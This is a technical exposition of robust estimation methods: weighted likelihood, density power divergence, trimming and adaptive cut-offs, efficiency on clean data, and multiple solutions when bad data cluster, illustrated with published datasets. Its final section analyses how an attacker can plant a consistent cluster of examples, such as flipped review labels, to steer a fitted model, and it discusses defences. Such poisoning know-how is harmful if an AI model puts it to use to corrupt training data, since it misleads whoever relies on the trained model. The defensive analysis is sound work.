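| τ | Data in the tail relative to the model | Weight, a = 1.01 | Weight, a = 1.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | Half | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| 0 | Equal | 1 | 1 |
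| 1 | Twice | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 11 times | 0.927 | 0.684 |
| 100 | 101 times | 0.385 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 501 times | 0.007 | 0.000 |

These weights discount data only lightly. At a = 1.01, a weight falls below one half only if the tail holds at least about 75 times as much data as the model predicts. No tail can hold more than all of the data, so this can happen only where the predicted share is below about 1.3%, which in a normal model means beyond about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean. Bad observations closer to the centre keep at least half their weight, however many there are.

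When a single reading among n is extreme, the tail holds 1/n of the data, so the reading's weight falls below one half only if the model's tail probability is below 1/(75n). For normal data, the reading must be more than 3.3 standard deviations from the mean when n is 30, and more than 4.2 when n is 1,000. The threshold automatically moves outward as the sample grows, as it should, because a large clean sample contains more extreme values than a small one.

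Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light show the effect of a. Two clear outliers raise the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance from 25.4 to 113.7. The weighted estimate is 25.3 at a = 1.01 and 24.0 at a = 1.1. Both fits give the outliers almost no weight, but the larger a also discounts ordinary measurements in the tails and so understates the variance.

### The iteration on the fruit-fly data

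Of the 34 males, 23 had no affected daughters, 7 had one, 3 had two, and one had 91. Under a Poisson model the score of a count x is x/θ − 1, so for given weights the solution of the weighted score equation is just a weighted average:

θ = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

One can start from the maximum likelihood estimate, 3.0588, and use the gamma-type weights with a = 1.01.

| Round | θ at the start | Weight of a 0 | Weight of a 1 | Weight of a 2 | Weight of the 91 | New θ |
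| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0588 | 0.898 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.4205 |
| 2 | 0.4205 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.3937 |
| 3 | 0.3937 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.3935 |

In the first round, the zeros lose a tenth of their weight even though nothing is wrong with them, because a Poisson model with a mean of 3.06 predicts that 4.7% of males will have no affected daughters, and 68% had none. The count of 91 loses all its weight in the same round, because even this model gives a count that high a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷. The next fit is therefore close to the good data, and the zeros get their full weight back.

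The males with two affected daughters end with a weight of 0.997. Four of the 34 males, or 11.8%, had at least two affected daughters, against a predicted 6.0%, so τ is 0.97. The final estimate is 0.3935, slightly below the 0.3939 obtained by deleting the outlying male. Majumder and colleagues report 0.3948, which is practically the same. Hellinger weights based on the Pearson residual reduce the weight of the males with two affected daughters further, to 0.94, and give an estimate of 0.383.

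Starting from the maximum likelihood estimate does not always work. For the ten readings that include the 103, with a known standard deviation of 0.2, that estimate is the mean, 19.31. All ten readings lie more than 40 standard deviations from it, so every weight is effectively zero and nothing is left to average. Starting from the median, 10.05, gives the 103 zero weight and the other nine readings weights of at least 0.99, and the estimate is 10.01.

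For this reason people usually start from a fit that is already robust. Agostinelli and Markatou start from least trimmed squares, so fixed trimming supplies the first guess and weighting refines it. Another approach is to fit the model to many small random subsets, in the hope that at least one contains no bad data. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, which becomes a serious problem when the bad data form a cluster.

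### Regression

In regression the observations don't share one distribution, because each response depends on its own inputs. The errors do, though. For a line with normal errors, the standardised errors

zᵢ = (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁xᵢ) / σ

follow a standard normal distribution when β₀, β₁ and σ are right. One can therefore compute tail or Pearson residuals for the z values, turn them into weights, refit by weighted least squares, update σ and repeat.

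Each point's weight depends only on how well it fits, not on how unusual its inputs are. Agostinelli and Markatou tested this on an artificial data set made by Hawkins, Bradu and Kass, which contains ten planted outliers and four other points with extreme inputs that follow the general pattern. Their estimator gave the ten outliers zero weight and the other four at least 0.987. Unlike filters that remove abnormal inputs, the estimator can use points like these four, which are often the most informative about the slope. The result depends on the starting fit, however, because extreme points that have already pulled the line towards themselves keep their weight.

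Majumder and colleagues apply the tail version to the Animals data, a standard test case containing the brain and body weights of 28 land animals. They model the logarithm of brain weight as a linear function of the logarithm of body weight.

| Method | β₀ | β₁ | σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.555 | 0.496 | 1.532 |
| Weighted likelihood, a = 1.05 | 1.805 | 0.767 | 0.313 |

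An animal ten times as heavy has a brain about 3.1 times as heavy according to the first line and 5.9 times as heavy according to the second. The spread around the line is five times smaller in the weighted fit.

Putting the published estimates back into the weight formula shows which species the fit discounts. Eight of the 28 have a weight of about 0.01 or less. Three are dinosaurs, whose brains were far smaller than the line predicts. The other five are humans, chimpanzees, two species of monkey and moles, whose brains are larger than it predicts. A weight near zero here means that a species does not follow the line that fits the other 20, even if its data are correct, as they are for humans. Whether to discount such a species depends on what one wants to know. The weighted line is clearly the better summary of the typical relation between brain and body weight, but it would be a bad guide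 to primates.

The mole's error is 2.9 standard deviations, which would give it a weight of 0.46 if it were the most extreme species on that side. Its weight is only 0.01 because the four primates lie further out and count towards the same tail. When the residual uses tail probabilities, an observation can lose weight because of others much further out, whereas with densities only nearby observations can reduce its weight.

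### More than one variable

With two variables, Majumder and colleagues replace the two tails with four quadrants around each observation. They take the quadrant to which the model gives the lowest probability and compare that probability with the share of the data in that quadrant. They tried this on the temperature and luminosity of stars in a cluster, where four stars lie far from the rest. The estimated correlation was −0.21 with maximum likelihood and 0.79 with weighted likelihood. A fixed-trimming method, the minimum covariance determinant, gave 0.65.

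The number of regions doubles with each extra variable, so 20 variables would require over a million regions per observation. In 2018 Claudio Agostinelli also objected that quadrants depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the data can change the weights and hence the fit. He replaced the tail probability with a measure that does not depend on the axes. In two dimensions, this measure is the smallest share of the data that any straight line through the point cuts off, and the residual compares it with the smallest share of the model's probability cut off the same way.

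Density estimation gets harder as dimensions are added, because the data become too sparse for the bumps around neighbouring observations to overlap. Agostinelli and Greco (2017) report in *Weighted likelihood estimation of multivariate location and scatter* that most density estimation software stopped at three dimensions, with one method reaching six. They therefore reduce each observation to a single number, its squared distance from the fitted centre, scaled by the fitted covariance. If p variables are jointly normal, these squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. The data and model can then be compared in one dimension however large p is, as long as there are more observations than variables.

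This reduction discards each observation's direction. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, the bad points stand out only by their shared direction, so the squared distances would look as the model predicts and every bad point would keep its weight. Weighted likelihood therefore measures agreement between data and model only in the chosen summary, and an attacker who knows the summary can try to leave it unchanged.

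### Density power divergence

A more common robust method today reduces weights without checking the data for disagreement at all. Basu and three other statisticians introduced the density power divergence in 1998, and Kobayashi (2025), in *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation*, describes it as a standard method in robust estimation. It multiplies each score by a power of the model density, f(x)ᵇ, with b at or above zero. The estimate solves

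(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)ᵇ u(xᵢ) − ∫ f(x)^(1+b) u(x) dx = 0

The integral is the first term's expected value on clean data, so subtracting it keeps the discounting from biasing the estimate. Setting b = 0 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values of b give more protection.

The two methods weight ordinary but infrequent observations differently. In the fruit-fly data, with θ at 0.3935 and b = 0.5, a male with two affected daughters gets 28% of the weight of a male with none, because twos are less likely than zeros under the model. Weighted likelihood gives him a weight of 0.997, because the number of such males is close to what the model predicts. Both methods give the count of 91 almost no weight.

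For normal data with b = 0.5, the power weight of a reading two standard deviations from the mean is always 37% of the weight of one at the centre. The model predicts that 2.3% of readings lie at least that far above the mean. If 2.3% do, the data match the model there, and weighted likelihood leaves their weight at 1. The power weight depends on the model alone, so it discounts good tail readings at every sample size, which makes the estimate less precise on clean data.

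Under density power divergence, an observation can have an effect even with zero weight. The 91 adds nothing to the sum, but it still counts among the 34 observations the sum is divided by, so the first term is slightly too small to balance the integral. As a count grows, its influence approaches a constant instead of returning to zero. Kobayashi proves that within a broad family of related methods, only the γ-divergence has an influence that returns to zero. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, so an observation with zero weight drops out of the equation.

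The power weight has the practical advantage of requiring only the model's probability for the observation, which any likelihood model can supply, however many variables there are. Weighted likelihood also requires an estimate of how much data lies near or beyond the observation, which is hard to make with many variables.

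## What weighting and trimming cost on clean data

Weighted likelihood sets its weights by the mismatch between the data and the model. On clean data, this mismatch shrinks as the sample grows, fast enough that in large samples the estimate is as precise as the maximum likelihood estimate.

### Why the weights stop mattering

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.3 to readings at or below some point. With 100 clean readings, the observed share there is typically off by about 0.05, and with 10,000 by about 0.005. The error is of order 1/√n, so at any fixed point the residual τ is of order 1/√n too. Expanding the weight function around zero gives

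w(τ) = w(0) + w′(0)τ + ½w″(τ*)τ²

for some τ* between 0 and τ. Since w(0) = 1 and w′(0) = 0, the weight differs from 1 only by a term in τ², which is of order 1/n.

Weights this close to 1 change the average score by an amount of order 1/n, while sampling alone gives it a random error of order 1/√n. With 10,000 readings, these are roughly 1/10,000 and 1/100. The weighted equation therefore has a solution that differs from the maximum likelihood estimate by much less than the standard error, and the variance of that solution approaches the lowest attainable as n grows. This argument requires w′(0) = 0, because otherwise the weights could change the average score by as much as sampling does.

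The tails need separate treatment because the extremes of a sample move outward as it grows. The highest of n clean readings always has 1/n of the data at or beyond it. The model's tail probability there is also about 1/n, but it varies from sample to sample, so the ratio of the two does not converge as n grows. At any sample size, there is about a 39% chance that the fraction of data in this tail is more than twice what the model predicts. With the gamma-type weights at a = 1.01, the highest reading loses more than half its weight in about 1.3% of clean samples, whether n is 30 or 30 million.

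Agostinelli and colleagues deal with this by splitting the sum: they set aside a region so far out that a large clean sample usually has no observations in it, and show that the squared residuals are small enough everywhere else. They also change the residual. In one dimension, the variance of Fₙ/F is (1 − F)/(nF), which grows without limit as F approaches zero. Dividing Fₙ − F by √F instead of F keeps the variance below 1/n. Their general theorem allows any power of F below 3/4, and for normal models they extend it to the first power, which gives the ordinary tail residual.

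The result assumes independent observations from one distribution, a correct model, a fixed number of parameters and a score with finite variance, among other conditions. Majumder and colleagues prove it for one parameter, and Agostinelli and colleagues prove it for several. Both proofs concern a solution near the true value but don't guarantee that an algorithm will find it.

Agostinelli, Marazzi and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Estimation of the Generalized Loggamma Model. The R Package robustloggamma*, take a single weighted step from a robust estimate and get full efficiency under the model. One step is sufficient if the starting estimate is good enough. In their example of 69 hospital costs, 54 observations have weights of practically 1. The other 15 have an average weight of 0.78, and only one has a weight below 0.1.

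### What fixed trimming gives up

For normal data with standard deviation 1, suppose we trim a share α from each end, and let q be the point that cuts off the upper α of the distribution. In large samples the variance of the trimmed mean is

(1/n) × [∫ x²φ(x) dx + 2αq²] / (1 − 2α)²

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs from −q to q. The term 2αq² treats each dropped reading as if it sat at the cut-off. With 10% trimmed from each end, q is 1.28 and the variance is 1.060/n, so the efficiency is 0.943. With 25% it is 0.837. These losses do not fade as the sample grows: a 10% trimmed mean of 10,000 clean readings is about as precise as the ordinary mean of 9,430.

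Least trimmed squares loses far more efficiency. If it keeps the residuals between −q and q, its efficiency under normal errors equals the integral in the formula above. The highest breakdown point requires discarding about half the data, which leaves an efficiency of 0.07. A trimmed mean that discards the same share, 25% from each end, has an efficiency of 0.84.

The difference arises because the trimmed mean must drop equal numbers of readings from both ends, while least trimmed squares can drop them from either. If the least trimmed squares fit drifts up slightly, it drops some readings at the bottom and keeps new ones at the top. The mean of the kept half then moves 86% as far as the fit did, so the fit is pulled only weakly back towards the truth and sampling noise has a large effect.

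The table gives large-sample efficiencies on clean normal data. For density power divergence with power b, the efficiency for estimating a normal mean is (1 + 2b)^(3/2) / (1 + b)³.

| Method | Setting | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood, weighted likelihood | any | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 5% from each end | 0.97 |
| | 10% from each end | 0.94 |
| | 25% from each end | 0.84 |
| Median | | 0.64 |
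| Density power divergence | b = 0.1 | 0.99 |
| | b = 0.5 | 0.84 |
| | b = 1 | 0.65 |
| Least trimmed squares | keeps 90% | 0.56 |
| | keeps 75% | 0.28 |
| | keeps 50% | 0.07 |

### Trimming with an adaptive cut-off

People rarely use least trimmed squares or similar methods as the final estimate. They commonly delete every observation whose residual from the robust fit exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, then refit by least squares. This recovers much of the lost efficiency, but the cut-off still removes about 1.2% of clean observations when their residuals are normal. *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (2026) compares cut-offs that remove 10%, 5% and 1% of clean observations, and shows that efficiency approaches 1 as the cut-off rises, although a very high cut-off also keeps more bad data.

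Gervini and Yohai (2002), in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, choose the cut-off from the data. For every t from 2.5 upwards, they compare the share of residuals larger than t in absolute value with the share a normal distribution predicts. The largest excess, d, estimates the share of outliers. They then remove the nd observations (rounded down) with the largest absolute residuals, where n is the sample size, and refit.

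Suppose 50 of 1,000 residuals lie beyond 5, where a normal distribution predicts almost none. Then d is about 0.05, and the method removes about 50 observations. If all 1,000 are clean, we expect 12.4 residuals beyond 2.5, give or take 3.5, so the method typically removes a few observations at most. The share it removes from clean data shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and Gervini and Yohai prove that the estimator is then fully efficient under normal errors. In large samples, the estimator also keeps the breakdown point of the robust fit it starts from.

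A method that removes observations outright, instead of giving them soft weights, can therefore also be fully efficient on clean data if the amount it removes depends on how far the data depart from the model. The extra bias is small. Gervini and Yohai started from least median of squares, a relative of least trimmed squares, which had a bias of 0.83 with 10% of the data at the worst possible point. Their method raised this to 0.85, while a competing robust method tuned for 95% efficiency had a bias of 0.95.

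Their simulations also show that efficiency approaches the large-sample result slowly as the sample grows. The table gives efficiencies for a regression with five coefficients and normal errors. The starting fit is an S-estimator, which picks the coefficients that minimise a robust measure of the spread of the residuals.

| Observations | Starting fit | Fixed cut-off of 2.5 | Adaptive cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
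| 20 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

With 50 observations or fewer, the adaptive cut-off has no advantage. *A robust approach for ROC curves with covariates* (2020) repeats Gervini and Yohai's warning that d can be large in small samples even when there are no outliers.

Full efficiency also requires normal errors. When Gervini and Yohai drew the errors from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the adaptive method with 1,000 observations had an efficiency of 0.89 relative to maximum likelihood under the correct distribution. Least squares, which is maximum likelihood for normal errors, had an efficiency of 0.51.

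### The price in small samples

Majumder and colleagues also ran their simulation of 30 normally distributed readings (mean 0, standard deviation 1) on contaminated data. They replaced some of the readings with draws from a normal distribution with the same mean but five times the spread. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated mean over 1,000 samples at each contamination rate, which is the average share of readings replaced.

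| Method | Clean | 10% bad | 20% bad | 30% bad | 50% bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0339 | 0.1179 | 0.1913 | 0.2839 | 0.4538 |
| Weighted, a = 1.01 | 0.0385 | 0.0526 | 0.0704 | 0.1147 | 0.2877 |
| Weighted, a = 1.02 | 0.0434 | 0.0577 | 0.0711 | 0.1045 | 0.2379 |

On clean data the efficiency is 0.88 at a = 1.01 and 0.78 at a = 1.02, although both settings are fully efficient in theory. A second clean run gave 0.91 and 0.75, and a run with exponential data gave 0.95 and 0.80. The stronger setting is worth using only when at least 30% of the data is contaminated.

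Some of this loss may come from how solutions were chosen rather than from the weights. Majumder and colleagues searched for solutions from 50 starting points per sample. When they found several, they took the one with the second-highest total weight, provided it kept at least a quarter of the possible total. That rule makes sense when the solution with the most weight is a compromise between good and bad data. But if a clean sample has two solutions, the rule can reject the one that uses the data most fully.

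At this sample size, ordinary trimming appears to have a lower mean squared error than weighted likelihood on both clean and contaminated data. The variance formula gives a 10% trimmed mean of 30 readings an error of about 0.035 on clean data and about 0.046 with 10% contamination. However, these figures come from a large-sample approximation, not from the simulated data used for weighted likelihood. *Robust statistical inference* (1996) is more favourable to weighting. It compared an earlier version of weighted likelihood with Huber's estimators and found weighting at least competitive under similar symmetric contamination.

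Agostinelli and colleagues also measured efficiency on clean data, in up to 20 dimensions. With the square-root residual, most of the efficiency ratios lie between 0.88 and 1.12, but one is 1.44. They ran only 100 repetitions per setting and started the algorithm from the true values, so we can't tell from these results how large the efficiency loss is in practice.

Robust estimates need not lose this much efficiency in small samples. The method in *High finite-sample efficiency and robustness based on distance-constrained maximum likelihood* (Maronna and Yohai, 2013) starts from a robust estimate, then maximises the ordinary likelihood among parameter values within a set distance of that estimate. On clean data the maximum likelihood estimate usually lies within this distance, so the method returns it. On bad data the limit keeps the result from moving far from the robust estimate.

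The comparison used regressions with five inputs. Each efficiency below is the lowest across five input distributions, and each error is the highest mean squared error found with 10% of the data corrupted.

| Method | Efficiency, n = 25 | Efficiency, n = 100 | Worst error, n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-estimator | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Adaptive cut-off | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Bondell–Stefanski | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
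| Distance-constrained likelihood | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The Bondell–Stefanski estimator, published the same year, has the highest possible breakdown point and almost full efficiency, but its worst error is more than three times that of the constrained method. An estimator with a high breakdown point can still have a very large error, because the breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite.

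### The influence-function objection

Weighted likelihood shares the influence function of maximum likelihood because any fully efficient estimator must. In large samples, the error of a well-behaved estimator is the average of its influence function, IF, over the observations, so its variance is the mean of IF² divided by n. If the estimator is right at every θ, a small change in θ must change the estimate by the same amount, which requires

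∫ IF(x) u(x) f(x) dx = 1

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean of IF² times the mean of u² is then at least 1. The mean of u² is the Fisher information I, so the variance is at least 1/(nI). The variance reaches this bound only if IF(x) = u(x)/I everywhere, which is the influence function of maximum likelihood.

A fully efficient estimator of a normal mean has the same influence function as maximum likelihood, x − θ, which is unbounded. An estimator with a bounded influence function therefore cannot be fully efficient. *The Minimum S-Divergence Estimator under Continuous Models* (2014) shows that influence is bounded for a family of estimators that includes density power divergence, whenever the power is above zero. *Influence Function Analysis of the Restricted Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2014) confirms that the estimators from which weighted likelihood derives all share the influence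 function of maximum likelihood when the model is correct.

This looks like a serious objection to calling weighted likelihood robust. The usual reply is that the influence function gives only the slope of the bias at zero contamination. If a share ε of the data sits at y, the bias is approximately

εT′(y) + ½ε²T″(y)

where T′ is the influence function and T″ the second derivative of the estimate with respect to ε. Majumder and colleagues worked this out for a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, with the bad data at 10. For maximum likelihood T″ is zero and the bias is exactly 9ε. For weighted likelihood T″ depends on the curvature of the weight function at zero, which is 1 − a for the gamma-type weights, and the predicted bias levels off as ε grows.

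The influence function is correct here only for amounts of contamination far smaller than any real sample can contain. Nine standard deviations above the mean, the model's tail probability is about 10⁻¹⁹, so at a = 1.01 a share of bad data of about 10⁻¹⁷ is enough to reach the 75-fold excess that halves a weight. Even one bad reading in a billion is a much larger share, 10⁻⁹.

According to *Bayesian Model Robustness via Disparities* (2011), Rudolf Beran noticed in 1977 that the influence function can be a poor guide for such estimators. Gervini and Yohai reach the same conclusion from regression. Their adaptive estimator has unbounded influence but can have the highest possible breakdown point. GM-estimators have bounded influence, but their breakdown point falls towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

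The trade-off between efficiency and robustness reappears at second order, where it depends on A″(0), the curvature of the residual adjustment function at zero. According to *Minimum disparity estimation in controlled branching processes* (2015), large negative values make the estimator robust, while a value of zero makes it second-order efficient, so it also avoids a smaller loss of information that first-order theory ignores. A″(0) is 0 for maximum likelihood, −½ for the Hellinger distance and −1 for the Kullback–Leibler version.

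### Small amounts of mild contamination

The objection still holds when the bad readings lie close to the good ones. For example, 10,000 readings with a standard deviation of 1 might include 100 bad ones that lie three standard deviations above the true mean. The standard error is 0.01, and the bad readings shift the ordinary mean by 0.03, or three standard errors. A 95% confidence interval extends only about two standard errors either way, so it will usually miss the true value.

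Weighted likelihood helps little here. The data contain about eight times as many readings that far up as the 0.13% the model predicts, but at a = 1.01 the bad readings still keep 95% of their weight. The bias is still about 2.8 standard errors. It would be about 1.6 for a 10% trimmed mean and 0.6 for density power divergence with b = 0.5. Both of these methods lost some efficiency on clean data, but they are clearly better here.

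A stronger setting starts to discount bad readings sooner, and at a = 1.05 they keep about 77% of their weight. But no fixed setting solves the problem if the share of bad data shrinks like 1/√n as the sample grows. The bias of maximum likelihood then shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so it stays a constant number of standard errors. For bad readings at a fixed distance, the excess over the model's prediction goes to zero and their weight returns to 1, so weighted likelihood ends up with the same bias.

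The sample size at which this happens depends very strongly on the distance. In the table, the share of bad data is set to 1/√n and a is set to 1.01.

| Distance of bad readings from the mean | Sample size above which they keep at least half their weight |
| --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations | any |
| 3 standard deviations | 100 |
| 4 standard deviations | 180,000 |
| 5 standard deviations | 2.2 billion |

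For gross errors the limit is irrelevant in practice, whereas for mild ones it already describes ordinary samples.

Whether such a bias counts as an error depends on what you want to estimate. In *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Risk in Robust Estimation*, Beran considers distributions within a Hellinger distance of order 1/√n of the model, which is too close for any test to reliably tell them apart from it. He judges an estimator by how close the fitted distribution comes to the actual distribution of the sample, including any contamination. By that standard, following a slight shift in the data can be correct. Someone who wants the mean of the good readings, or a classifier that predicts the correct labels, has to count the effect of that shift as bias.

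## Clustered bad data and the problem of several solutions

Weighted likelihood handles scattered gross errors well. If the errors lie close together, they can look like good data under a different fit, and the weighted score equation can then have several solutions.

Majumder and colleagues studied this with a mixture of two normal distributions, both with standard deviation 1. A share ε of the readings comes from the distribution centred at 5, and the rest come from the one centred at 0. They fitted a normal model with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation of 1, and used the mixture distribution itself instead of samples, so the results have no sampling error.

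With ε = 0.1 and a = 1.05, a model centred at 0 gives no weight to the readings around 5. It predicts about three readings in ten million at or above 5, but 5% of the data lie there. A model centred at 5 gives no weight to the readings around 0, even though they make up nine-tenths of the data, because it predicts about three readings in ten million at or below 0, where 45% of the data lie.

The model centred at 5 also predicts ten times as many readings above 5 as there are, but this hardly affects the weights. An excess of data can raise the residual to 10⁶ or more, but a shortage cannot take it below −1, and at τ = −0.9 the weight is still 0.93. The weights therefore barely penalise a fit that explains only a small part of the data.

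With clean data there is one solution. With 10% contamination or more there are three: one near 0, one near 5 and one in between. The middle one must exist because, as the candidate mean increases, the weighted score changes from positive to negative at each outer solution, so it has to change back somewhere between them. If the groups are only four standard deviations apart, the extra solutions don't appear until contamination reaches 20%, probably because the upper edge of the larger group overlaps the smaller group and pulls any fit there downwards.

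### Two species of beetle

The same thing happens with real data. Majumder and colleagues took one measurement, an angle, from 21 flea beetles of the species *concinna* and 22 of the species *heptapotamica*. They fitted a single normal distribution to all 43, with unknown mean and variance and a = 1.02, and found three solutions. The last column gives the sum of the published weights.

| Solution | Mean | Variance | Weights of *concinna* | Weights of *heptapotamica* | Total weight |
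| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compromise | 12.05 | 4.83 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 42.9 |
| *Concinna* | 14.06 | 0.82 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0, except one of 0.48 | 21.1 |
| *Heptapotamica* | 10.05 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.97 to 1.00, except one of 0.57 | 21.4 |

The compromise is almost the same as the maximum likelihood fit, which has a mean of 12.05 and a variance of 4.95. Its weights are close to 1 because the model can widen to cover both species. Its standard deviation is 2.2, so both species' means lie within one standard deviation of the centre, and neither tail holds much more data than the model predicts. Counting only the data in the tails misses the shortage of beetles around 12.

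The three solutions would be a useful discovery for a biologist who did not know that there were two species. But not every extra solution should be read that way. In a regression on 41 measurements of voltage drop, Majumder and colleagues found slopes of 0.19 (the compromise), 0.93 and −0.66. They interpret the last two as describing different parts of the data. But the line with slope −0.66 has an error standard deviation of 0.0001, compared with 0.39 for the line with slope 0.93, which suggests that the −0.66 line passes almost exactly through a few points. When the model's spread can shrink, a few points that happen to line up may be enough to create a solution.

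### When weighting is worse than doing nothing

Majumder and colleagues also simulated 1,000 samples of 30 readings each from the mixture with centres at 0 and 5. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated mean, whose correct value is 0.

| Contamination | Maximum likelihood | Weighted, a = 1.01 | Weighted, a = 1.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| 10% | 0.367 | 0.063 | 0.053 |
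| 20% | 1.14 | 0.149 | 0.091 |
| 30% | 2.47 | 0.551 | 0.473 |
| 40% | 4.35 | 3.72 | 3.49 |
| 50% | 6.46 | 11.0 | 10.7 |

At 10% contamination, weighting reduces the error to about a sixth. At 50% it makes the error much larger, because the method settles on one group with no means of identifying the right one. If it settles on the wrong group, at 5, half the time, the mean squared error is about 5²/2 = 12.5. Maximum likelihood lands between the groups every time, near 2.5. That is half as far off as the wrong group, so its mean squared error is about 2.5² = 6.25.

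At 40% contamination, most of the error also seems to come from picking the wrong group. Each wrong pick adds about 25 to the squared error, so an average of 3.72 corresponds to wrong picks in roughly 15% of samples. The bad readings outnumber the good ones in about 10% of samples of 30 and equal them in another 8%. A stronger setting of *a* barely helps, because the weights within each solution are already close to 0 or 1.

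Clustering causes the damage here. In the earlier simulation, where the bad readings were spread out, weighting still beat maximum likelihood at 50% contamination.

### Where to start

The iteration can reach different solutions depending on the starting fit. Majumder and colleagues repeated the beetle analysis with two measurements per beetle. The iteration reached the compromise solution when it started from the maximum likelihood fit to all 43 beetles, and a single species' solution when it started from the fit to that species.

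In 1998, Markatou, Basu and Lindsay proposed starting from fits to many small random subsets, which is also a way to search for all the solutions. In the simulation above, Majumder and colleagues drew 50 subsets of three readings from each sample. Even with 40% contamination, about 22% of such subsets contain no bad readings, so at least one of the 50 is almost certain to be clean. *Weighted likelihood methods for robust fitting of wrapped models for p-torus data* (2024) reports that a few subsets are usually enough and very often lead to the same solution.

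Larger models need larger subsets, which are less likely to be clean. In their 2025 work on data depth, Agostinelli and colleagues used 500 subsets, each with one more observation than the model has parameters. The table shows the consequences for a multivariate normal model with 20% contamination.

| Variables | Subset size | Chance that at least one of 500 subsets is clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
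| 2 | 6 | practically 100% |
| 5 | 21 | 99% |
| 10 | 66 | 0.02% |
| 20 | 231 | practically zero |

A subset with a few bad observations can still lead to the right solution, but random search gets harder. With at least 20% contamination and more than one variable, Agostinelli and colleagues did as well or better by starting from the most central observation. The iteration always reached a robust solution when they started it from the true values. When they started it from values computed from the data, this solution was harder to reach if the bad data were numerous, tightly clustered and far from the good data.

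Another option is to start from an estimate with a high breakdown point. In simulations with the loggamma software, Agostinelli and colleagues found that the weighted fit kept the starting estimate's breakdown point, whether they took one step or iterated fully. Agostinelli and Greco used six deterministic starting fits on samples of 100 observations of ten variables, with 20% of the data in a tight cluster. The weighted fit became less accurate only when the cluster lay two standard deviations from the centre in each variable, and more distant clusters did little harm.

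High-breakdown methods fit the majority of the data, so they can fail when no group forms a majority. Agostinelli and colleagues analysed two sound frequencies from 304 recordings, split evenly between two vowels. Three high-breakdown methods, including the minimum covariance determinant, gave nearly the same fit as maximum likelihood, a compromise between the two vowels. Weighted likelihood, when started from 500 random subsets, found this compromise and also a separate solution for each vowel.

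### Choosing among the solutions

When a search finds several solutions, the analyst must still choose between them. Majumder and colleagues took the solution with the second-highest total weight. This rule relies on the compromise having the highest total and the larger group the next highest. In the beetle data it selects *heptapotamica*, with a total weight of 21.4 against 21.1. If the search misses the compromise, the larger group has the highest total and the rule can select the smaller group.

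One can also choose the solution whose model is closest to the data. Beyaztas and Bandyopadhyay (2020), in *Robust Estimation for Linear Panel Data Models*, do this with the Hellinger distance, and explain that the choice gives weighted likelihood the highest possible breakdown point, one half. This guarantee concerns bad data that move arbitrarily far away, and it is less helpful when they are closer. The Hellinger distance falls as the overlap

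∫ √(f(x) m(x)) dx

rises, where f is the data density and m the model density. If each beetle species is normal with the estimates above, the overlap is about 0.94 for the compromise and 0.74 for either species, so the rule would choose the compromise. For two equal groups in a large sample, it keeps doing so until they are about 9.5 standard deviations apart.

Agostinelli (2006), in *Notes on Pearson residuals and weighted likelihood estimating equations*, proposed a criterion that instead penalises solutions for predicting data where there are almost none. If the good data have density g and a share ε of all the data is bad, the overall density is at least (1 − ε)g, so at the correct fit the Pearson residual in a large sample is never below −ε. A compromise fit predicts data in the gap between the groups, and if that gap is nearly empty, the residual there is close to −1. The criterion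 picks the solution whose fitted model puts the least probability where the residual is below −0.95.

Saraceno and colleagues applied it to pairs of angles from a protein, where they had found three solutions. Two resembled maximum likelihood fits, with most weights above 0.5, and had probabilities of 0.204 and 0.280. The third gave almost no weight to nearly half the data and fitted the densest region. They chose this third solution because its probability was practically zero.

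This criterion is good at rejecting compromises between groups but cannot reliably choose between the groups themselves. By the same argument, the residual at a fit to the bad group is never below −(1 − ε). With 30% contamination this bound is −0.7, well above the cut-off of −0.95, so the fit passes. In large samples, a fit to any bad cluster with more than 5% of the data can pass.

### A cluster planted by an attacker

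The weights measure how well each example agrees with a fit, so an attacker who plants consistent examples can create a fit that matches them. In the normal mixture, planted readings making up a tenth of the data were enough to create a solution that gives them nearly full weight and almost all the others none. The planted readings don't need to outnumber the good ones if they can influence where the iteration starts. The final weights would not reveal the problem, because the honest data look like outliers at the wrong solution.

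Although the search for a high-breakdown start can fail in high dimensions, such a start is a reasonable defence if the planted examples are a clear minority of the examples that determine the targeted behaviour. In the earlier example of product reviews, the flipped labels were only 5% of the data but the majority for one brand, so any method that fits the larger group would fit the flipped labels for that brand.

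Better statistics cannot solve this problem without more information. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, suggest returning a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. This can work even when most of the data are bad. We can then use a few verified examples to choose between the candidates, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list.

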